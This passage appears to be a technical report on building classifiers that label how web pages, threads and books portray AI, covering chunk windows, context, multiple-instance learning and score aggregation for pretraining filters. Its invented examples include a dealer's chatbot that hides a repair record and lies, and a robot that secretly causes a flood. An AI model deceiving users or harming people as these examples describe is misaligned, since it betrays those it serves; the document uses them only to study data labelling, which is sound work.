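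Shorter windows helped the original model more than a longer input did. The model scored 28% when it read only the opening of test documents of 1,000 and 1,800 tokens. It scored 33% when the limit was raised to 2,048 tokens, enough for the whole document, and 40% when it was run on overlapping windows of 312 tokens and the most confident answer was used. Khan and T believe that the gain comes from the shorter windows containing less distracting text, not from finding the right window. They used synthetic documents and a single family of models, and did not run this comparison on the version trained on long documents, which might not need short windows.

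Longer windows dilute AI text in the same way. The two chatbot posts can fill a 512-token window, but they can make up at most 49% of a 2,048-token window and 12% of an 8,192-token one. A 60-token mention makes up 12% of the shortest window and 0.7% of the longest. Even shorter chunks can lose context. For example, a 128-token chunk of the defence might include the statement that "it" recommended an inspection but not the text that identifies "it".

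Chunk length seems to matter much less for labels that apply to a whole document. *Long-length Legal Document Classification* (Wan, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2019) sorted 28,445 company filings, averaging nearly 25,000 words, into five types after splitting each filing into between 1 and 50 chunks. The simpler classifier's F-score was 97.0 out of 100 with one chunk, 98.0 with five and 97.3 with fifty. Like Cabrera-Diego's document types, a filing's type shows throughout the text, so these small differences offer little guidance on finding a passage that takes up 5% of a page.

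A sensible starting point for labelling AI portrayal is therefore to use overlapping windows of a few hundred tokens, each starting at a natural boundary where one exists. The evidence is indirect, so a developer would need to test this on pages with known AI passages.

### Threads and books

Forum threads contain repeated text because many people quote the post they are answering. If four later replies each quoted 150 tokens of the complaint, the car thread would contain 1,600 tokens of AI text out of 20,600, or 7.8%, although nobody had made a new claim about the chatbot. A quotation can give the classifier useful context for a reply, so it makes sense to keep it when scoring the passage but exclude it when counting tokens.

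Post boundaries are also easily lost when a tool converts an HTML page to plain text, which has no tags to mark where one post ends and the next begins. FineWeb used Trafilatura for this step, and Gan and colleagues used Trafilatura together with a faster tool, Resiliparse. A program can guess the boundaries from line breaks, user names and dates, or a developer can return to the original HTML. CORTEX makes the HTML easier to find because it stores each page's web address and its record number in the web archive.

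Books usually have clear chapters, but a chapter is often too long for a small encoder. If the family novel has 40 chapters of 3,000 tokens each, the robot scene takes up half of one chapter but only 1.25% of the book. An encoder with an 8,192-token input can read that chapter whole, while a 512-token encoder needs 11 overlapping windows for the chapter and 468 for the novel. Reading only the opening makes even less sense for a book than for a web page, because the first 512 tokens may contain little more than a title page, a copyright notice and a dedication.

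If a corpus already stores books or transcripts in pieces, each piece counts as a document. A page label may then work better, because the piece with the robot scene looks much like a short story about a robot. But the cuts may split the scene, and the pieces may no longer show which book they came from. For interviews, cutting just before each question keeps each answer with its question.

### What scoring every passage costs

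Scoring all 78 overlapping windows in the car thread means running the classifier 78 times instead of once. This need not take 78 times as long, because a graphics processor can handle several windows at once. Khan and T took 226 milliseconds to scan an 1,800-token document in 11 windows, compared with 87 milliseconds for a single full window of 512 tokens. A single pass over a similar amount of text, with a 2,048-token limit, took 117 milliseconds. A single pass loses this speed advantage when the input is very long. In batches of eight, inputs that filled a 4,096-token limit took 14.4 times as long as inputs that filled a 512-token limit, but had only 9.6 times as many tokens. These times are approximate because other jobs were using the same processor.

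Across a whole corpus the difference is much smaller than 78 to 1, because most pages are short. More than half of the pages in DCLM-Baseline have at least 512 tokens, so an opening of up to 512 tokens averages between 256 and 512. The mean page has 1,235 tokens, so reading every token once means processing between 2.4 and 4.8 times as many tokens as reading only the openings. Using overlapping windows with a stride of half a window less than doubles that.

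A word search could reduce the computation further, since it takes far less than running an encoder. Tice and colleagues' word list flagged 9.3% of their pretraining tokens. If a developer scored overlapping windows only on the flagged pages, the classifier would read the equivalent of less than 19% of the corpus's tokens. Scoring just the opening of every page in a corpus like DCLM-Baseline would mean reading at least 21%. The windows would cover the chatbot posts in the car thread, but the classifier would not score any AI story that the word list missed.

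## When a passage depends on the rest of the page

Cutting at post boundaries gives a classifier whole posts, but the correct label for a post can still depend on text outside it. The table lists five invented passages whose labels change after reading the rest of the page. The first four could come from the car thread, and the fifth could come from the family novel if it had a plot twist.

| Passage | What the rest of the page adds | Label alone | Label in context |
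|---|---|---|---|
| "It told you to get an inspection." | An earlier post introduces the chatbot | No AI | AI behaves well |
| A quotation: "The chatbot hid the repair record." | The person quoting this goes on to reject it | AI behaves badly | Neither |
| "Finally, a machine you can trust." | The post is a sarcastic reply to the complaint | AI behaves well | AI behaves badly |
| "That one lies to everybody." | The post answers a question about the chatbot from forty posts earlier | No AI | AI behaves badly |
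| A robot carries a child out of a flooded house. | A later chapter reveals that the robot caused the flood | AI behaves well | AI behaves badly |

Search engines have the same trouble with pronouns and indirect references. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) gives the example of a document about Chicago that calls it "the city", so a reader needs the earlier text to know which city is meant. Names can cause the same problem in fiction. If a novel introduces Wren as a household robot in its first chapter and uses only the name after that, a passage from chapter 20 looks like a scene about a person.

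A classifier may need to read the text on both sides of a passage, because earlier text can explain a pronoun or a name and later text can contain a rebuttal or a plot twist. It is less obvious whether a later twist should change the label of a scene in which a kind robot rescues someone. Developers label text because of what a model might learn from it, and the model reads only part of a long page at once. Tice and colleagues used sequences of at most 16,384 tokens, even in midtraining. If the twist comes 90,000 tokens after the rescue, no sequence contains both, and the model learns to predict a scene in which a robot is kind.

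The same limit affects the car thread. If the thread starts at the beginning of one of the team's 2,048-token pretraining sequences, a later sequence ends at token 12,288, partway through the complaint, and the next one includes only the last 212 tokens of the complaint before the defence. This is a reason to give the classifier roughly as much context as the model will have in training. It isn't decisive, because the hypothesis behind portrayal labels depends on models carrying what they learn from one text over to another. A model might connect the rescue and the flood through the robot's name even if it never reads the two chapters together.

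### A podcast that does not name AI

A real example is the podcast excerpt that Tice and colleagues' word list flagged. After about 180 words advertising the networking course, the interview resumes for 35 words, in which a speaker predicts that humans and "another intelligent human-like species" would be in "genocidal conflict" until one side lost. The document ends with a question about the course's name and its answer. The document contains neither "AI" nor "robot".

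According to the caption, however, such documents include explicit references to "genocidal conflict" between humans and AIs. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that the team used in a separate analysis, also filtered the document.

The full transcript, on podcast host Jordan Harbinger's website, suggests another meaning. Before the advertisement, his guest, Byron Reese, argues that intelligence is so volatile that planets with several intelligent species die out. Right after the line about conflict, Reese mentions that there "used to be other sapiens", and the two men discuss whether humans would have hunted an equally intelligent species to extinction. They are talking about other kinds of human, or at least about species that evolved.

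Harbinger apparently says the line, since the transcript marks no change of speaker just before it and Reese then replies. A reader could easily attribute it to Reese, because it comes right after the words "Now, back to Byron Reese". Harbinger does mention AI about 13 minutes earlier in the interview, saying that many people are afraid of losing their humanity through it.

| Method | What it uses | Likely result |
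|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Listed terms anywhere in the document | Removes everything, including the advertisement |
| Passage reader | The 35 words alone | Conflict with an unnamed intelligence, which could be an AI, an alien or an extinct human |
| Page reader | The full interview | The line is about other human species, and AI gets a passing mention elsewhere |

Tice and colleagues don't say which terms triggered the flag. The filter probably matched some broader term for an intelligent being, and the team wanted to catch conflicts between people and other non-human intelligences. The flag is defensible by that standard, but the line doesn't support the narrower claim that it is about AI.

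A classifier that reads whole documents might not have helped. The document starts with the advertisement and ends with a question about it, so the corpus appears to have stored this piece of the transcript separately. Reese's reply about other sapiens would have settled the matter, but the document ends one line before it.

### How often context changes a label

The available measurements come from other subjects, mainly toxic comments and people's opinions. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of crowd-workers. One group saw each comment alone, while the other also saw the discussion title and the parent comment (the one being replied to). One of the paper's examples is "Great argument!", which sounds friendly until one reads the parent comment, which calls someone stupid.

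The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only by the workers who saw the context, and four only by those who didn't. These differences are large relative to the number of comments labelled toxic. The workers without context labelled 11 as toxic and those with context labelled 16, and only seven comments were in both sets. If the labels made with context are correct, the labels made without it had a precision of 64% (7 out of 11) and a recall of 44% (7 out of 16).

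Passages about AI are also rare on a page like the car thread, so the overall rate of changed labels could be low even if many of those passages are mislabelled. But the numbers in this experiment are very small, and some of the changes may come from differences between the two groups of workers.

People don't always use context when they have it. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the preceding comments, but the workers tended to ignore them completely. The team then showed only the parent comment and asked whether it was more, less or equally toxic compared with the comment being labelled, which forced workers to read it. People are likely to ignore context in the same way when asked to label AI passages "in context" on a 20,000-token page.

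The team trained several classifiers on a larger set of 20,000 comments, and adding the parent comment did not consistently improve them. The score of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, rose from 79.3 to 81.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but the difference was not statistically significant. The score of BERT, a standard encoder, fell from 75.9 to 73.3. Pavlopoulos and colleagues think that context-dependent comments were too rare for the classifiers to learn from or for failures on them to affect the average much.

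A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), supports this explanation. Perspective made larger errors on posts whose toxicity depended more on the parent comment, whether or not it was given that comment. The paper suggests that context may visibly help only on such posts. A random sample of passages may contain very few that need context, so a developer who tests an AI portrayal classifier on one could wrongly conclude that context is useless.

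More recent research on stance, meaning whether a writer favours or opposes something, uses whole conversations. *C-MTCSD* (2025) presents Chinese comment threads up to six turns deep. One of its topics is Apollo Go, a robotaxi service, so some of the comments are about an AI system. The paper reports that commenters often don't name what they are discussing, and that finding explicit mentions is not enough to work out what their words refer to. *MT2-CSD* (2025), which introduces 24,457 labelled examples, reports that methods that ignore context often struggle with conversations. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance* (2026) says in its review of this work that newer methods use the structure of the dialogue to recover what a single post leaves out.

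That is useful for labelling forum threads, but a writer's stance on AI can differ from how they portray it. Someone may oppose robotaxis because they threaten drivers' jobs, yet describe one that drives perfectly.

### Adding context to each passage

The easiest remedy is to put the page's title in front of every passage. With a title such as "Our robot vacuum after one year", it is clear what every "it" on the page refers to. The car thread's title would mention only second-hand cars, so it would not help with the chatbot. Section headings can be more informative because they are closer to the passage.

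A developer can also include neighbouring passages. For a forum post, the most useful neighbour is the post it answers, which may be far up the thread, so the program needs the reply links as well as the order of the posts. A 512-token encoder can't fit both the complaint and the defence. An encoder with a larger limit could, but the classifier would then have to label the defence without letting the complaint before it distort the label. Khan and T's experiments, in which added text lowered accuracy, suggest that this is hard. The training examples would need to mark the passage to be labelled, and many would need neighbours with a different label.

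A language model can write a summary of the page, or a note explaining each passage, for the classifier to read with the passage. Another method, late chunking, encodes the page before cutting it into chunks. The encoder reads the whole document in one pass and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the token and the text around it. The vector for "he" in the fifth paragraph can therefore contain some information about a name in the first. A program then averages the vectors within each chunk.

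*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) compares these methods in search, where the system has to find the chunk that answers a question. The researchers designed some tests to depend on context. For the football test, they used a language model to remove the person's name from every paragraph except the first in encyclopedia articles about people, then wrote questions that included the name. The insurance test uses one long report that often names a country only in a section title. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the right chunk is nearer the top of the first ten results.

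| Method | Football | Insurance | Covid-19 papers | Milliseconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chunk encoded alone | 19.1 | 12.4 | 61.7 | 18 |
| A language model adds context to each chunk | 53.9 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 1,891 |
| Late chunking | 54.6 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 16 |
| Late chunking with extra training | 63.9 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 15 |

Context helped greatly when the researchers had removed the names or when the names appeared only in a heading. Notes from a language model worked well but took more than 100 times as long, which would be a serious obstacle for a corpus of hundreds of millions of pages. A summary may also omit what the classifier needs. For example, a short summary of the car thread could easily leave out the chatbot.

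On the Covid-19 papers, late chunking made retrieval worse. The questions mostly matched exact medical terms in the right chunk, so information from the rest of the paper was noise. The extra training, which rewarded the encoder for keeping chunks of the same document distinct, recovered most of the loss. In a portrayal classifier, the same noise could make a post about rust look slightly like a post about a chatbot in the same thread.

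The developers trained the encoder on documents of up to 8,192 tokens, but one test used fast-food companies' sustainability reports, which average about 25,000 tokens. The researchers tried late chunking within overlapping windows of 8,192 tokens and then on each full report. To their surprise, late chunking scored 43.1 on the full reports and 25.4 within the windows.

This suggests that cutting a page before encoding it can lose useful information even when the windows are long. However, the test had only 36 questions about 30 reports. It also measured retrieval, which depends on knowing whose report a chunk comes from because companies' reports resemble one another. A portrayal label depends instead on what the AI does. An encoder without the extra training scored 36.8 when it processed each chunk alone, which is better than the windows did, but the result doesn't show that windows are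 worse than having no context.

### Long-context models as span markers

A large language model could read the whole page, mark every span of text about AI, and label how each span portrays AI. In principle, this handles pronouns, rebuttals and plot twists in one step, and the car thread fits easily into the input of current models. The main risk is that the model overlooks a short passage in a long page.

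In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on questions whose answers lay in about 20,000 tokens of related but useless text, the length of the car thread. They varied how much relevant text the models received. In the general-knowledge test, for example, the shortest version was the single sentence with the answer, and the longest was that sentence's whole paragraph plus several paragraphs on either side. Models did worse with the short versions, and their accuracy depended more on where the relevant text appeared, with better results near the beginning.

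GPT-4o answered 98% of the biomedical questions correctly when it received only the shortest relevant text, without the distracting material, so the short texts were not too hard in themselves. A brief mention of AI in the middle of a thread resembles the difficult condition in this experiment. However, the models tested are now old, and each had a specific question to answer, whereas a span marker has to find every relevant passage on the page.

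Newer models still seem to have this problem. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark factual statements in pretraining documents, a task close to marking AI passages. While testing prompts, they noticed "a sharp degradation in annotation quality" as documents grew longer, although they give no figures. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) found that language models extracting facts about politicians missed more facts as the input grew.

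*MemoryDocDataSet* (2026) tests systems with questions about conversations and long documents. A system that could read 60,000 tokens barely outperformed one that read 4,096, with F-scores of 0.323 and 0.317. But the long-context system was worse at declining to answer when it should have, with an accuracy of 84% against 94%. A span marker would make the equivalent mistake if it marked passages as AI on a page that has none.

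Novels may be especially difficult. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) measured how much of a book's content six models included in their summaries. Recall of fine details was up to 0.10 lower for some parts of a book than for its beginning or end, and it varied more with position in narrative text than in analytical text. A single robot scene in the middle of a family novel is the kind of detail most at risk of being missed, although a summary has to leave things out, so an omission doesn't prove that the model missed the scene.

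Feldman and colleagues partly solved this problem by giving Gemini a document in 512-token chunks within a single conversation, so that it marked one chunk at a time with the earlier ones still available. They report that this "dramatically increased annotation quality" but used more tokens. If the car thread were split into 40 chunks of 500 tokens, the model would have to process about 410,000 tokens of thread text, unless the system stores and reuses its work on earlier chunks. The model also marks each chunk before it reads the next, so it would label the complaint before seeing the defence. A second pass could correct such labels but would use still more tokens.

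Running Gemini on a whole corpus was too expensive, so the team used its marks on a small set of documents to train an encoder that tags the start and end of each span. The encoder also can't alter the words, because it only marks positions in the original text. A language model that copies out a page with marks added may change the wording, especially in long documents. But any errors Gemini makes on long pages could pass into the encoder's training data.

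A developer could also give the long-context model a narrower job, such as listing every AI on a page and the names used for it. The passage classifier would receive that list with each passage and could recognize Wren as a robot in chapter 20. The political biography study gives some support to condensing text first. When the researchers turned their sources into a structured summary, recall was 17.2 points higher than when they gave the model long Wikipedia text, and precision was only 0.9 points lower. But if the model leaves Wren off the list, the classifier could miss every later scene that uses only the name.

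## Training a passage classifier from page labels

A passage classifier learns from labelled examples, and page labels take much less work to collect than passage labels. *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis* (Angelidis and Lapata, 2017) describes labelling single sentences or phrases as "laborious and expensive". Some page labels already exist, such as the star ratings on online reviews. Readers don't rate web pages for how they portray AI, but a developer can ask a language model one yes-or-no question about each page. Labelling the car thread by chunk takes 40 such questions, and labelling it by token takes 20,000 decisions.

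Several methods try to train a passage classifier from page labels alone. The evidence on them comes from reviews, medical text and medical images, and none of it concerns AI portrayal.

### Giving every chunk its page's label

The simplest method copies the page's label onto each of its chunks. If a developer labels the car thread "AI appears", all 40 chunks get that label, and it is wrong for 38 of them. Copying the label produces no errors for the short news item about the bank's chatbot, but 236 or 237 for the family novel, which is cut into 240 chunks. If the developer instead labels the thread "no AI" because its main subject is cars, the label is right for 38 chunks and wrong for the only two that contain AI text.

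A classifier can still learn something from labels this bad, because posts about car problems such as rust also appear on pages that never mention AI, where they inherit the correct label. Suppose half the training text comes from threads like this one and half from car threads with no AI in them. Posts about AI then always carry the label "AI", and ordinary car posts carry it 49% of the time. A classifier that learned these frequencies would score posts about AI near 1 and car posts near 0.49, so it would rank them correctly. The car posts would fall only just below a threshold of 0.5, but adding more pages without AI would lower their scores. If only a tenth of the text came from threads that mention AI, car posts would carry the wrong label about 10% of the time.

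This correction doesn't work for text that isn't about AI but occurs mostly on AI pages. If dealers' chatbots come up mainly in threads about buying cars online, the classifier will learn to treat online car sales as a sign of AI.

### Multiple-instance learning

Multiple-instance learning treats each page as a "bag" of passages and uses only the bag's label, rather than copying that label to every passage. In the standard version, a page is positive if at least one of its passages is positive, which is the any-passage rule. Angelidis and Lapata trace the idea to Keeler and Rumelhart, who in 1992 trained a system to read handwritten postcodes without specifying where each digit was. Dietterich and colleagues used it in 1997 to predict drug activity, and Andrews and Hofmann applied it to text in 2004.

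A negative page label gives more information about individual chunks than a positive one, as Raff and Holt (2023) explain in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*. If a 40-chunk thread is labelled negative, all 40 chunks are negative, whereas a positive label means only that at least one chunk is positive. Both inferences require the label to mean "AI appears somewhere on this page". If it means "AI is the main subject", the car thread is labelled negative, and training teaches the classifier that posts about chatbots are not about AI.

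During training, a network gives each passage *k* a score *p*ₖ between 0 and 1, and a pooling rule combines the scores into a page score *P*. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, treat *P* as the probability that the page is positive and choose the network that makes the known page labels most likely. For one page, this means minimizing

loss = −*Y* log *P* − (1 − *Y*) log(1 − *P*),

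where *Y* is 1 for a positive page and 0 for a negative one. Training works through gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a given score changed slightly. If a passage's gradient is zero, the network learns nothing from that passage in that step.

Under maximum pooling, *P* is the highest passage score on the page, so only the top passage receives a gradient. Suppose early in training the network gives the joke about the satnav 0.35, the complaint about the chatbot 0.30 and everything else less. Training then raises the joke's score, while the complaint receives no gradient. Pages that contain similar jokes and no AI may later correct this. But even when the complaint has the top score, 0.95, the defence receives no gradient from this page, and the loss is only 0.05. The network can therefore label pages well while it misses every AI passage except the most obvious one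 on each page. Ilse and colleagues also warn that gradients can become too small to learn from when a network trains through a maximum.

Averaging the scores has the opposite fault. Every passage receives the same gradient, so training raises the scores of the posts about rust as strongly as those of the posts about the chatbot. A perfect passage classifier would give the car thread an average of 2/40, or 0.05, and the loss would be high.

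Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights. In the version by Ilse and colleagues, an encoder first turns each passage into a vector *h*ₖ. A second, smaller network gives the passage an importance *e*ₖ = *w*ᵀ tanh(*V h*ₖ), where training sets the numbers in *w* and *V*. The weight of the passage is

*a*ₖ = exp(*e*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*e*ⱼ),

so the weights on a page are all positive and add up to 1. The page's vector is the weighted sum Σ *a*ₖ*h*ₖ, and a final classifier turns it into *P*. The loss is the same as before.

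Every passage now receives some gradient through its vector and some through its weight, both proportional to *a*ₖ. At the start, each chunk of the car thread has a weight of about 0.025. If training works, the weight moves to the two chatbot posts and the other 38 chunks receive less and less gradient. If all the weight moves to the complaint, the result is much like maximum pooling.

These weights are not passage labels, because they add up to 1 even on a page with no AI content, where some passage must still have the largest weight. Angelidis and Lapata avoid this problem with a network that predicts a label for each passage and then applies the weights to those predictions, so that *P* = Σ *a*ₖ*p*ₖ. After training, a developer can discard the pooling step and keep the passage classifier. The table compares the methods on a positive page with *K* passages.

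| Method | Page score *P* | Gradient on the score of passage *k* | Chunks of the car thread that training pushes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited labels | None | −1/*p*ₖ | All 40 |
| Maximum | Highest *p*ₖ | −1/*P* for the top passage, 0 for the rest | One |
| Average | Σ *p*ₖ / *K* | −1/(*KP*) | All 40, equally |
| Attention over passage scores | Σ *a*ₖ*p*ₖ | −*a*ₖ/*P* | All 40, in proportion to their weights |

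### Results on reviews

Angelidis and Lapata tested their method on sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Their two collections contain about 335,000 Yelp reviews of local businesses and 348,000 IMDB film reviews, and the reviews' ratings were the only labels used in training. For the test, crowd-workers labelled every sentence and clause in 197 reviews. The table gives F-scores out of 100, averaged over the three labels.

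| Method | Yelp sentences | Yelp clauses | IMDB sentences | IMDB clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a label for the review and give it to every passage | 55 | 51 | 48 | 50 |
| Predict a label for each passage | 61 | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| The same, with each prediction scaled by its attention weight | 63 | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Train on labelled passages | 56 | 60 | 58 | 63 |

Copying the review's label to each passage did worst on neutral passages, which are the equivalent of posts about rust. On neutral passages from Yelp, copying had an F-score of 5, compared with 40 for predicting each passage's label separately.

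The classifier in the last row was trained on only one or two thousand labelled passages. The network trained on ratings needed a few thousand reviews to beat it on three of the four sets, and never beat it on IMDB clauses. Page labels can therefore replace passage labels here, but a developer needs more of them.

Reviews are also an easy case because the average Yelp review has only nine sentences, many of them relevant to the rating. Only two of the car thread's 40 chunks are relevant to its label.

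### When attention points to the wrong passage

A network can label pages accurately without identifying the passages that justify the label. In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) trained Longformer, an encoder for long inputs, on film reviews with only a label for each review. They then checked whether its attention scores picked out the words that people had marked as evidence for a positive label. The F-score was above 93 out of 100 for the reviews, but between 5.9 and 6.9 for the words, compared with 5.5 for random guessing.

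One cause resembles the weakness of maximum pooling. The training rule for the added attention layer acted directly on only the highest and lowest token scores in a review, and Bujel and colleagues found that about 5% of tokens received a training signal. They changed the rule to train the highest-scoring tokens, a fixed share of the total, towards the review's label and the rest towards zero, which raised the score for words to 14.1. Also encoding each sentence separately raised it to 25.5 but slightly lowered accuracy on whole reviews. They based the fixed share on how much evidence the data typically contained. That would be hard to do for AI text, since the relevant share is 1.25% in the novel and 100% in the news item.

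Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) offer a second explanation in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*. Modern encoders mix information between tokens many times before the final attention layer weighs them, so by then many tokens contain information about the whole sentence. In one example, the layer gave every word a score of 0.99. Squaring the scores to exaggerate their differences raised the F-score from 8 to 67 for finding words that express uncertainty. The problem is less severe in older networks. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (2018) used one and found that attention weights located the relevant words better than the alternatives on all three of its tasks.

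Late chunking, which encodes the whole page before splitting it into passages, could cause the same problem between passages. If the vector for a rust post contains enough information about the chatbot, the network can label the page from that post. This gives developers who train on page labels a reason to encode each passage separately, even though some passages then lose context they need.

In medical scans, the gap between performance on whole scans and on individual slices can be large. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, trained networks to detect bleeding in head scans using one label per scan, then tested whether the networks could identify the slices with bleeding. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attention pooling scored 0.919 for scans and 0.736 for slices. Maximum pooling over the slices' vectors scored 0.888 for scans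 and 0.286 for slices, well below chance. A rule that always chose the middle of the scan scored 0.850 for slices.

*GCE-MIL* (2026), a paper on tissue images, argues that attention weights can miss the right evidence because training rewards only a correct label for the whole image. A network can also learn to rely on the absence of a passage. If every thread without AI text in the training data happened to contain a moderator's notice, a network could learn to flag any thread that lacked one. Raff and Holt planted false clues of this kind in artificial data and reversed them at test time. Five popular designs, including attention pooling, failed at least one of the tests. Maximum pooling over scores, an older design that scores each passage separately and takes the highest score, passed the basic test, because the absence of a passage can't raise the maximum. It is therefore safer in this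 respect, although it learns from fewer passages.

Two checks can reveal some of these failures without any passage labels. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) kept only the fifth of each film review that their network ranked as most relevant and gave it to a separate classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% on a random fifth. The second check removes the passages with the most attention first, which should steadily lower the network's confidence. *CAR-MIL* (2026) reports that confidence does not reliably fall this way with standard attention pooling.

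### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) labelled tokens without asking people or language models to mark each one. They wanted to remove medical text from FineWeb-Edu so that models trained on the rest would know less medicine. Their labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a few active features out of thousands. Many of these features match topics that people can name.

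The researchers used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. Claude 3.5 Haiku generated a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified each description as medical or not. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features had activations on it at least four standard deviations above the mean. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until no more tokens changed. The label can therefore cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only the last word.

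Running Gemma over a whole pretraining corpus would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and trained a cheaper classifier on it. They trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and joined their internal vectors for each token. A simple formula, fitted on 8.2 million tokens, turns the joined vectors into a score. Reading in both directions helps with words like "virus", which can refer to a disease or to malicious software.

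The final token classifier had an F-score of 0.894 on test pages from FineWeb-Edu, and a document classifier of the same design had 0.941. The two scores measure agreement with different labels, so the higher one doesn't show that labelling documents works better. The token classifier was compared with the autoencoder's labels, which the researchers call noisy, so its score drops whenever it corrects an error in those labels. The document classifier was compared with labels from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each document was "explicitly focused" on medical science or research.

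The two classifiers also detect different things. The document label records whether medicine is the main subject, so the document classifier can label a page correctly and still miss a medical passage in it. The medical data contain many such pages. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but about 77% contained at least one token that the token classifier labelled medical.

### Coarse and weak labels

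Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on inherited labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or single sentences, and each token received the label of its document or sentence. These classifiers were only slightly worse at matching the autoencoder's labels than one trained on those labels directly. They were also only slightly worse as filters, although the gap grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered text.

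This is encouraging for anyone who has only page labels, but medical pages are more uniform than the car thread. The autoencoder identified about half the tokens as medical in documents that the classifier flagged as medical. At that proportion, ordinary text in the earlier half-and-half mixture would inherit the wrong label a third of the time, compared with 49% for threads like the car one. About three-quarters of the classifiers' training documents came from academic papers and similar collections, which tend to stay on one subject, so their passages are even less likely to inherit the wrong label.

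In another experiment, the researchers trained a much smaller classifier as a poor teacher and used its labels to train the full-sized one. The full-sized token classifier became better than its teacher, but the full-sized document classifier was consistently worse than its teacher. The paper doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that a thousand-token page provides a thousand token labels but only one document label, so the token classifier sees many more examples in which the teacher's mistakes can cancel out. More labels would help only with scattered mistakes, and not if the teacher always overlooked characters like Wren, the novel's robot with a human name.

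### Why AI portrayal may be harder

Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary. "Catheter" is a medical word on almost any page, so a classifier can learn it from very rough labels. Finding text about AI is similar, at least when the text uses words such as "chatbot". Individual words are less useful for identifying how the AI behaves. "The chatbot lied to the dealer" and "The dealer lied to the chatbot" contain the same words, but only the first shows an AI behaving badly. A sparse autoencoder might have one feature for AI and another for deception. Both could be active in each sentence, so a rule that requires both features would label the sentences alike.

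A single token often doesn't contain enough information to determine its label. For example, a chatbot's claim about a car may be deceptive only because the chatbot had the repair record, a fact that may not appear until the next sentence. Extending a label to neighbouring tokens can mark the whole episode as text about AI, but it doesn't determine who deceived whom.

Passages can also inherit the wrong portrayal label. If a developer labels the car thread "AI behaves badly" because of the complaint, the defence inherits that label, and the classifier learns that a chatbot recommending an inspection is misbehaving. The developer could instead give each page two labels, one for whether any passage shows an AI behaving badly and one for whether any shows an AI behaving well. These would at least fit the any-passage rule, and the thread would be positive for both. Maximum pooling could then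 train one classifier on the complaint and the other on the defence, if each post already had the highest score for its label.

The results on reviews give some hope, since Angelidis and Lapata's network learned to separate praise from criticism within a review. But reviewers use words such as "divine" and "horrible", while a story can show an AI betraying someone without using any negative words. Rathi and Radford mention filtering stories about misaligned AI as a possible use of their method, but they only hypothesize that their results extend to it.

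A developer could therefore split the task. Page labels may be good enough to train a classifier that finds passages about AI. To train one that classifies how the AI behaves, it makes more sense to have a language model label several thousand of those passages directly, with enough context to show who did what. The sample should include pairs like the complaint and the defence, which share nearly all their vocabulary but need opposite labels.

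## Turning passage scores into a page label

A passage classifier gives the car thread 40 scores, and a developer who wants one label for the thread has to combine them. Suppose a fairly accurate classifier for text about AI gives 0.92 to the complaint about the chatbot, 0.80 to the defence and 0.02 to each of the other 38 chunks, including those that mention a robot car wash and a satnav. The thread's score can be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.99, depending on the aggregation rule.

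The published evidence on these rules comes from filters for biology, medicine and text quality, from search engines, and from legal and clinical documents, and none of it concerns how pages portray AI.

### The rules and their results

In these formulas, a page has *K* passages, *p*ₖ is the score of passage *k*, *t*ₖ is its length in tokens and *P* is the page score. Σ and Π are the sum and product over all passages.

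| Rule | Page score *P* | Car thread |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | The highest *p*ₖ | 0.92 |
| Mean | Σ *p*ₖ / *K* | 0.062 |
| Mean of the top *m* | Sum of the *m* highest scores, divided by *m* | 0.44 for the top 10% |
| Noisy-or | 1 − Π (1 − *p*ₖ) | 0.99 |
| Relevant share | Tokens in passages with *p*ₖ above 0.5, divided by Σ *t*ₖ | 0.05 |

The 40 scores add up to 0.92 + 0.80 + 38 × 0.02 = 2.48, so the mean is 2.48 / 40 = 0.062. The top 10% of the thread is four chunks, two of which have nothing to do with AI, so their mean is (0.92 + 0.80 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.44. Noisy-or treats each score as the chance that a passage is relevant and calculates the chance that at least one is, which for the thread is 1 − 0.08 × 0.20 × 0.98³⁸, or about 0.99. The relevant share is still 5%, since only the two chatbot posts score above 0.5.

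Applying the rules to several pages shows their differences more clearly. Suppose the news item about the bank's chatbot is a single chunk that scores 0.95. The robot scene fills three of the novel's 240 chunks, and those three score 0.90 each. Every chunk without AI scores 0.02.

| Page | Maximum | Mean | Top 10% | Noisy-or | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car thread | 0.92 | 0.062 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 5% |
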